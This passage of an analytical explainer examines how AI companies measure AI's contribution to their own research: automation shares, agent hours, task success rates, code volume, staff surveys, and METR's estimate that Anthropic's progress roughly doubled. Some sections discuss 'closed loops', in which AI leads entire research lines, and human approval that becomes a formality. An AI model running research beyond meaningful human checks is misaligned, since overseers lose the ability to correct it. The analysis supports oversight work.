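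Before Anthropic published the index, a reader made this objection in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The reader called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because it doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. According to an earlier post on the same blog, the share of code that AI writes has a related problem, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

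"Useless" seems too harsh, because the extra experiments are real work and some may lead to discoveries. A laboratory that runs 50 more experiments a month with little human direction has also changed in a way that matters for oversight. But the new share doesn't show whether AI can now do the other 90 tasks, which is what someone interested in its research ability would want to know.

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. One solution is to fix a basket of goods and track its price. An evaluator could likewise fix a list of tasks and their weights, and rate the same list every few months. In the example, the original 100 tasks would still give a share of 10%.

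However, the result would depend on which month the task list comes from. Anthropic drew its tasks from July 2026, when Claude was already doing much of the work. If it used the same list for February, the two months are comparable, but the list may include tasks that hardly existed in February. If it used a different list, part of the rise may come from the change in tasks.

A fixed list would also go out of date. Denain, Kwon and Ho expect some tasks to disappear. For example, AI systems may not need to write each other memos summarising the main findings. They also warn that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of what human researchers do today would capture none of that progress.

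### Averages can hide fully AI-led research

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag what they call closed loops, lines of research in which AI leads every task. In a closed loop, AI can make one improvement after another with little human direction, while the company as a whole still appears to depend on its staff.

How common closed loops are depends on whether AI-led tasks cluster. Suppose each line of research consists of five tasks. If AI had an independent 26% chance of leading each task, it would lead all five in only about one line in 840 (0.26^5 ≈ 0.0012).

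But AI-led tasks probably do cluster, because a field that suits AI at one stage is likely to suit it at others. When the goal is to make a program run faster, for example, AI can propose a change, write it, test it and measure the result within minutes. Suppose AI leads 80% of the tasks in fields like this, which make up a quarter of the laboratory's work, and 8% of the tasks everywhere else. The average is still 26%, but in the fields that suit AI, it would lead all five tasks in about a third of the lines of research.

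Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any measured part of the company's research, which suggests that people still supervise every kind of task it examined. But a line of research can involve many kinds of task, and Anthropic has published only overall shares, so the absence of AL5 work doesn't show how many lines are at AL4 from beginning to end.

Pistillo and colleagues treat research at AL4 throughout as effectively automated. This may go too far, since a person at AL4 still corrects the work and approves the output. The automation level alone doesn't show how carefully that person checks. If they check carefully, nothing gets adopted without human judgement, but if they approve whatever they see, the difference between AL4 and AL5 is mostly a formality.

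The research's potential effects also matter. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with one that designs new kinds of model and works on the alignment of successor models. Each might lead every task in its line of research, but the first can affect how efficiently models run, while the second could influence what the next model is like and how the company tests it.

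## Do more code, agent hours and faster work show greater research ability?

Someone has to judge who is leading a piece of work to assign it an automation level. AI companies also have figures that need less judgement, such as how long their agents run and how much code their staff produce. OpenAI has published the most detailed set. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, mostly covers January to August. A second report with the same main title followed on 18 November and extends the figures to October.

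### Agents run for longer than people work

OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one.

By October the figure was 5.7, but OpenAI seems to have changed the unit. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which includes weekends. If researchers work five days out of seven, that is about 8 per working day, or 2.6 times August's 3.1. Comparing 5.7 directly with 3.1 gives an increase of only 1.8 times. The same conversion turns May's figure of 0.5 into 0.7, which fits OpenAI's statement that before June, agents ran for less time than people worked.

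The August figure measures how long agents ran, which is an input to research, and agents can run for days without producing anything useful. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

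An agent that watches a training run for a week adds 168 hours, or 21 agent-workdays, if its waiting time counts. An engineer who checked the same run for ten minutes twice a day would spend less than two and a half hours on it. In other cases, running time can understate what agents do, because they usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Researchers can also add agent hours by running more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If four agents attempt the same problem and the researcher keeps only the best answer, agent hours quadruple but the researcher still gets one answer.

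Spending has grown even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, daily spending rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. These amounts show that OpenAI considers agents worth a lot of computing power, but they depend on list prices. If researchers switch to a model that costs twice as much per word, their spending doubles for the same work.

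Very large increases partly reflect a low starting point. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise since December in output for the typical research employee, but the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year.

Company rules affect usage too. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of concerns about its cyber abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The restrictions reduced the model's role without making it less capable.

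### How often agents succeed

Success rates are better evidence of ability because they measure whether the work got done. OpenAI ran an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI used only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, meaning evidence that settled whether the work had succeeded. It excluded uncertain cases and omitted from its graph any points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

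The November report gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones from September. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its method in between. The two reports also seem to treat human help differently. In September, a task could count as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

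Requiring a clear outcome probably raises the success rate. If 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes, and agents succeed at 30 of those and 10 of the other 40, the published rate is 50% while the true rate is 40%. The time estimates are another source of error, since nobody timed a person on most of these tasks. If the classifier overestimates how long people need, easy tasks end up in the longer groups and make agents look better at long tasks than they are.

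Other problems make agents look worse than they are. Researchers sometimes give ambiguous or impossible instructions, and the software that an agent depends on can fail. Naam tries to correct for these problems and estimates that OpenAI's agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes, meaning that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person that long. His estimate for Google's agents, apparently without that correction, is about nine minutes. On METR's test tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours.

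Part of this gap arises because the people METR hires don't know the projects and so take longer. But even in OpenAI's own figures, agents succeed at nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, yet only become reliable on tasks about a tenth as long. The difference is larger than in the earlier imaginary example, where the 80% time horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. So agents in real work may often fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, such as an unclear request or missing background knowledge.

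### A changing mix of tasks

The success rate can also rise because researchers have changed what they ask agents to do, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 80% on monitoring tasks and 20% on coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 5% of their work, the overall success rate is (0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 23%. If monitoring grows to 43% of their work, the overall rate rises to 46% without the agents improving at either kind of task. OpenAI found the same increase for two-to-four-hour tasks.

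This example is extreme, but OpenAI's tasks do differ enough in difficulty for the mix to matter:

| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

In September, OpenAI reported that people were using agents notably more for technical help and monitoring than in January. Agents succeed most often at these two kinds of work in the table, so the change in the mix of work may well have contributed to the rise.

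A change in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement. As agents get better, researchers give them harder problems, and OpenAI's researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If an agent used to fix simple faults and now has to find obscure ones that take a person just as long, its success rate could stay the same while its ability grows. OpenAI could largely correct for this by publishing the success rate for each kind of task in both months, then averaging the rates using the same weights for both months.

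Differences in success between types of task are informative even without a trend. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. Analytical tasks may have a higher success rate than infrastructure tasks because a request for analysis can be a short question about one graph, and because the classifier may accept a plausible explanation more readily than code that crashes. The gap therefore doesn't show that agents are better at analysis than at programming in general.

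When agents monitor training runs, most checks on a healthy run should find nothing wrong, so an agent that always reported no problems would usually be right. We can't tell whether a rate of 79% is impressive without knowing how many of the runs had faults and how many of those faults the agents caught.

### What the volume of code measures

Anthropic has published figures for the share of its code that Claude writes and the total amount of code per engineer. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records don't include some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

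Daily code output per engineer rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It had been constant from 2021 to 2024, so the rise probably doesn't continue an older trend. It began when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and steepened when models started working alone for longer.

A high share of code written by Claude doesn't show that people have stopped writing code. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines are still more than the engineer wrote before. Some of those 160 are also generated automatically, so people may be writing less than they used to, but we can't tell from the share alone.

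More code can mean more useful work. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Nobody had thought the problem worth four years of an engineer's time, so the fixes were worth less to the company than what an engineer would usually do in that time.

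Anthropic also measures whether the code works. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, compared with 26% six months earlier. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% that OpenAI reports for four-to-eight-hour tasks, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by length. An open-ended task may take less time than a well-defined one. Anthropic's figure also lacks an independent judge, since a Claude model assesses the sessions.

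How often OpenAI's staff ask colleagues for technical help may be harder to distort, because they have little reason to ask for less just to make AI look good. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions have moved. This decline is evidence that OpenAI's agents can solve technical problems, but that is only a small part of research.

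### Why faster coding has a limited effect

Research includes a lot besides coding, so Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, limits how much faster coding can help. Imagine a project that takes ten hours, five for coding and five for everything else. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes half an hour and the project takes 5.5 hours. The researcher works 10/5.5, or about 1.8, times as fast. In the formula given earlier, this is

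overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even if coding took no time, the other five hours would remain, so the researcher could work at most twice as fast.

After the tenfold speed-up, coding takes only 9% of the project's time, so further progress in coding has little effect. Doubling its speed again would raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 1.9, while instead halving the time for everything else would raise it to 3.3. This is why OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main constraint on progress.

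Computing power can also limit how many experiments researchers run. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level on record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that the increase accompanied greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that the company had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without Codex.

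Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same kind of project. If they did, someone who finished 1.8 times as many projects would produce 1.8 times as much code, and even infinitely fast coding would only double their code output. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code therefore means that its staff now produce much more code for each unit of other work.

### What eight times as much code could imply

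Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much more research gets done when code output rises eightfold. He calls this measure researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. The estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

Kwa starts with a formula that economists often use for production with two inputs:

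research output = *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*)

Here *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, such as planning and writing, and *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *a* at 0.5, roughly the median of the guesses he collected. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work, so *N* stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

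The formula assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate extent. For example, a researcher might test ten ideas in code and spend less time thinking about which one is best. Kwa therefore also tries a more general formula in which the two are easier or harder to exchange. He assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. For an eightfold rise in code, his model gives:

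| How easily code can replace other work | Coding speed per hour | Time spent coding | Other work done | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times as fast | 17% | 1.7 times as much | 2.7 |
| Moderately | 8 times as fast | 50% | Unchanged | 2.8 |
| Easily | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | About a third as much | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers have little use for more of it, so they would produce eight times as much only if it took extremely little time, which would also leave them more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, a smaller gain in speed is enough to make them spend most of their day on it, but they then do less other work.

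The result is much more sensitive to Kwa's guess about the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. With his basic formula, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

### Objections to Kwa's estimate

AI tends to write longer code than people do. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote more lines on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). If Anthropic's code is longer by Kwa's central figure of 1.83, the real increase is 8/1.83, or about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2.1.

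Kwa thinks longer code can't explain most of the rise. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier.

Much of the extra code may also be of little use. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR generate code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of them suggested that Anthropic's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. The useful increase would then be 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7-fold, for an uplift of only 1.6. Some code, such as product improvements, may be valuable to Anthropic without contributing to research.

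The model estimates the value of code from how people choose to spend their time, so its estimate is wrong if they choose badly. People might write more code because AI has made it fun or because others pay attention to how much they write. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious incentive but not subtler ones.

On the other hand, Kwa leaves out AI's help with planning, analysis and writing, which would raise the uplift. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true value is probably above 2. A range of about 1.5 to 3 seems easier to defend, because the result depends heavily on the share of time previously spent coding and on how useful the new code is.

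Anthropic could narrow this range with little effort. A reader of Kwa's argument suggested taking large samples of code written by people and by AI, then having models delete as many lines as possible without changing what the programs do. If twice the share of the AI's code were unnecessary as of the human code, evaluators could lower the eightfold figure to account for the difference.

Even a precise estimate would describe researchers working with AI, so it wouldn't show what the AI could do by itself. It also wouldn't directly measure the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power too. Kwa uses a rule of thumb for how much researchers' work and computing power each contribute to convert an uplift of 2.8 into overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

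### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Asking the researchers is simpler, but people can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers used models from early 2025 and some had little experience with such tools. METR's follow-up in 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help, so the study probably underestimated the benefit. METR's later pilot study compared two models on one fixed task and avoided this problem because everyone had AI.

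People may continue to misjudge how much AI speeds up their work even after it stops slowing them down. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects is useful because it excludes extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

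The developers in 2025 overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same when they gave a poll result of 4, the true multiple would be about 2.7. Nobody knows whether the bias is still that large, and it could have shrunk as people gained experience. But 2.7 is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, so the poll result and the estimate don't necessarily conflict.

Surveys can also ask whether AI could replace a researcher. For its February Risk Report, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff and reported that none expected this within three months. In its May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

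A sample of 16 can miss a sizeable minority. If 17% of the staff had thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. METR recommended larger samples, more finely graded answers and other evidence that would change earlier.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the original report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. The survey may therefore have led to a correct conclusion without being good evidence for it.

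### What researchers would give up

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what their team would give up to keep its coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

These answers allow a rough calculation. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person with agents is worth at least 10/6, or about 1.7, people without them. By the rule of thumb that Kwa uses, losing 30% of computing power would slow progress by about 15%, and agents would need to make researchers only 1.3 times as productive to make up for that.

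Both figures are well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. The comparison is loose because the companies, models and questions differ, but it suggests that people give more modest answers when they have to say what they would give up in exchange. They didn't actually have to give anything up, and other things could have influenced their answers. Some may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues, and a team that lost people for only three months would keep much of the knowledge they had contributed.

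OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have help from its latest internal model or from a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model, according to Infobae. This shows that they find it more convenient or more useful than the engineer with the older model, at least for the help they usually want. But a researcher might prefer an assistant that answers at once and works all night even if a person would have better judgement. Their choice is also weak evidence that the model could do their own jobs.

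### Who had the key ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of the ideas, although AI helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, researchers in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves) and in safety monitoring again credited people with every idea they named.

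Researchers who worked on pre-training, the main stage at which a model learns from data, said that for GPT-6.2 Astra they had started developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification.

This evidence measures research ability more directly than any count of code or hours, but there is little of it and it relies on memory. Researchers might give AI too little credit because ideas bring them recognition, or too much because they work at a company that sells AI. It is also hard to divide credit for an idea that came out of a long conversation.

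OpenAI's usage data are consistent with people still doing most of the planning. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction. But the amount of text is a poor measure of how important the ideas are. A single sentence from Codex could change the direction of a project, yet it would count for far less in these data than a routine program thousands of lines long.

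The researchers mostly think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents produce sloppy work that people must check closely before using it at a larger scale. One pre-training researcher was confident of being the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but not that this would last long.

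How much this matters for danger depends partly on how AI research advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model with poor research taste could still greatly speed up research by doing that work well, and figures for code and successful tasks would be more informative than they seem. But someone still has to decide what to scale up. Anthropic's staff now generate far more ideas and tools with AI than the company can pursue, so choosing well among them has become more valuable.

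OpenAI could strengthen its evidence about ideas by having researchers record the source of each idea when it comes up, before anyone knows whether it will work. It currently asks about the ideas that ended up in a finished model. If Codex proposed a thousand ideas and two succeeded, while researchers proposed twenty and ten succeeded, a record of the successes alone would show that Codex supplied a sixth of them, but not that 0.2% of its ideas succeeded, compared with 50% of the researchers' ideas.

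## Has AI progress sped up, and how much of that is due to AI?

Code, agent hours and staff surveys describe how AI companies do their research. If AI has made that research much faster, the companies' models should also be improving faster than before. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase.

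### How a capabilities index works

To measure the rate of progress over several years, evaluators need a scale that stays useful for that long. Any single benchmark eventually saturates, so a capabilities index combines many benchmarks, both easy and hard, into one score per model. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has adapted it for its own use as the AECI.

Both use item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different exams. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

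expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *s* is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one ten points above it should score 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of *s* that best fit all the real scores at once.

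The models don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new model took only a hard one. If a third model took both, its scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so evaluators can compare the other two models.

According to hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so hugobowne warns that the same number of points can mean different things on Anthropic's index and Epoch's.

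The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The best models have improved by about 14 points a year on this index, so the interval covers more than seven months of progress.

### Reading acceleration from the index

To look for acceleration, evaluators plot the scores of a company's best models against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date:

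score before the date = *c* + *b*₁*t*

score after the date = *c* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time, *T* is the chosen date, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the points gained per year before and after *T*. The slope ratio is *b*₂/*b*₁. If a company's models gained 14 points a year until October 2025 and 26.6 points in the following year, the slope ratio is 26.6/14 = 1.9.

A slope ratio measures acceleration from every cause, so it would also rise if the company hired more people or discovered a better training method. The ratio counts each point as equal progress anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 1.22 when *s* = 0.2. But a step from 150 to 160 may not matter as much for research, or for danger, as a step from 130 to 140.

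Fitting two straight lines also assumes that progress changes speed once and then stays at the new speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compares several kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It fits each curve to part of the data and checks how well the curve predicts the rest. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

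### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR carried out its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could examine. The list includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
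- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and chips
- computing power for training
- staff numbers, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met with METR frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

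METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies give it free access to their models, so METR too is under some pressure to stay on good terms with them.

The most valuable part of METR's data was probably the scores for models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

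Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the statistical interval, presumably because it allows for problems with the index as well as chance. Most of the METR staff on the project accept the judgement, but the team had disagreements.

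The result went against METR's expectations. In its summary, reproduced in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material.

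Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat quotes. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger.

That is a reasonable argument for hiding how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a weaker one for hiding how much each cause contributes. A competitor would learn little from being told that better data accounts for a tenth of the acceleration. Even percentages might reveal where to look, though, so it is not easy to decide what to keep secret.

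Even full publication might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. The 1.9 estimate is easier to evaluate than the rest because METR published its interval and base period.

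### Computing power did not cause it

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Computing power may still have contributed to progress. For example, if a company's computing power grows fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it contributes to progress in both periods, but its steady growth can't explain why progress has sped up.

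Some outside analysts had suspected that Claude Mythos Preview stood out because it was larger than earlier Claude models. If so, progress might slow again once computing power returned to its usual trend. METR had the figures to check this, which outsiders lacked, and its finding makes this explanation much less likely.

The finding also means that everything other than computing power must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. If computing power accounts for half of normal progress and continues at its old rate, the other half has to run at 2.8 times its old rate, because (1 + 2.8)/2 = 1.9.

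The remaining possible causes of any speedup include better algorithms and data, more staff, more computing power for experiments, and AI itself. These causes overlap, because AI can help researchers find a better algorithm and staff can use extra chips to run more AI agents.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It reached the figure by judgement after ruling out training compute, examining other possible causes and interviewing staff. Readers can't repeat the reasoning because the public version omits much of the evidence.

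METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since then. So AI may not have started the acceleration, even if it now accounts for most of it. This seems plausible, since Claude's role in Anthropic's research expanded greatly during 2026.

The 80% figure is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress. Suppose progress runs at exactly 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for exactly 80% of the extra 0.9. AI's part is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7.

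Without AI, Anthropic's progress would now run at 1.18 times the old rate, because the other causes contribute 0.18. With AI, it runs at 1.9 times the old rate, so AI makes Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

| Acceleration from all causes | AI's share of the increase | Rate without AI | Rate with AI divided by rate without it |
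|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 |

Most headlines reported only the total increase, not the part due to AI. If the 1.9 figure is right but AI caused only half of the increase, then AI makes Anthropic about 30% faster.

These figures also describe people and AI working together. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk assessment for overlooking that AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR believed this was happening.

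### Why a twelvefold gain fits a doubling poorly

In informal polls on Slack, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this is double the gain they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

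Kwa (2026) guesses that AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, a 12-fold productivity gain would make overall progress about four times as fast. That is outside even METR's wider range, so the polls probably overstate the gain in research.

Overall progress that is about 1.7 times as fast implies that each researcher is about 2.7 times as productive. This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely on his judgement of how much researchers contribute to progress, and his estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, when the models were weaker.

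### How the base period affects the ratio

A slope ratio can be high because progress is fast now or because it was slow before. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a company gained 10 points in one year, 18 in the next and 27 in the third, its third-year gain would be 1.9 times the average of the first two years, 1.5 times the second year's gain and 2.7 times the first year's.

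A company's early rate could be low because it was slow to adopt a method its competitors already used. It would then progress quickly while catching up, even without help from AI. The best protection is to publish the ratio for several reasonable base periods. If the ratios are similar, the choice of base period matters little.

Choosing the date at which the two lines meet causes a similar problem. Random variation makes almost any series look steeper after some dates than after others, so evaluators who choose the date after looking at the graph will tend to overestimate the acceleration. They could avoid this by fixing the date in advance or by choosing it for a reason unrelated to the scores. For example, they could use the date when staff first got a capable coding agent.

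### A jump or a new trend?

Anthropic has few frontier models to fit a trend line to. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, it fitted a line to eight models and found growth of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above it.

That pattern could have been a single jump rather than a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year, then makes a one-time gain of 6 extra points. After six months, it has gained 7 + 6 = 13 points instead of 7, so it seems to be progressing 1.9 times as fast. After a year, it has gained 20 points instead of 14, and the ratio has fallen to 1.4.

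A ratio of 1.9 that lasts a full year is therefore harder to explain by a single jump of this size. Mowshowitz writes that such a jump could explain the results from the public models alone, but not those from the unreleased ones. Adding the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. This is one of the stronger parts of METR's case, though three models trained within about four months are a small sample, and they may share the same new methods.

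Measurement error also affects the ratio. In the example with 26.6 points of growth, if the latest score were three points too high, the true ratio would be about 1.7.

### Easily checked tasks and home-made tests

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Naam's argument that benchmarks with clear-cut answers favour AI applies to it, but doesn't by itself undermine the ratio. If models have always improved half as fast at messy work as on benchmarks, both slopes fall by half and the ratio is still 1.9.

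The ratio would be misleading if the gap between models' performance on benchmarks and on messy work had recently widened. If companies had started to train their models much more heavily on automatically graded tasks, the index could have accelerated while performance on messy work kept improving at its old rate. METR says the focus on such tasks is one reason its estimate might be too high, but it also saw evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

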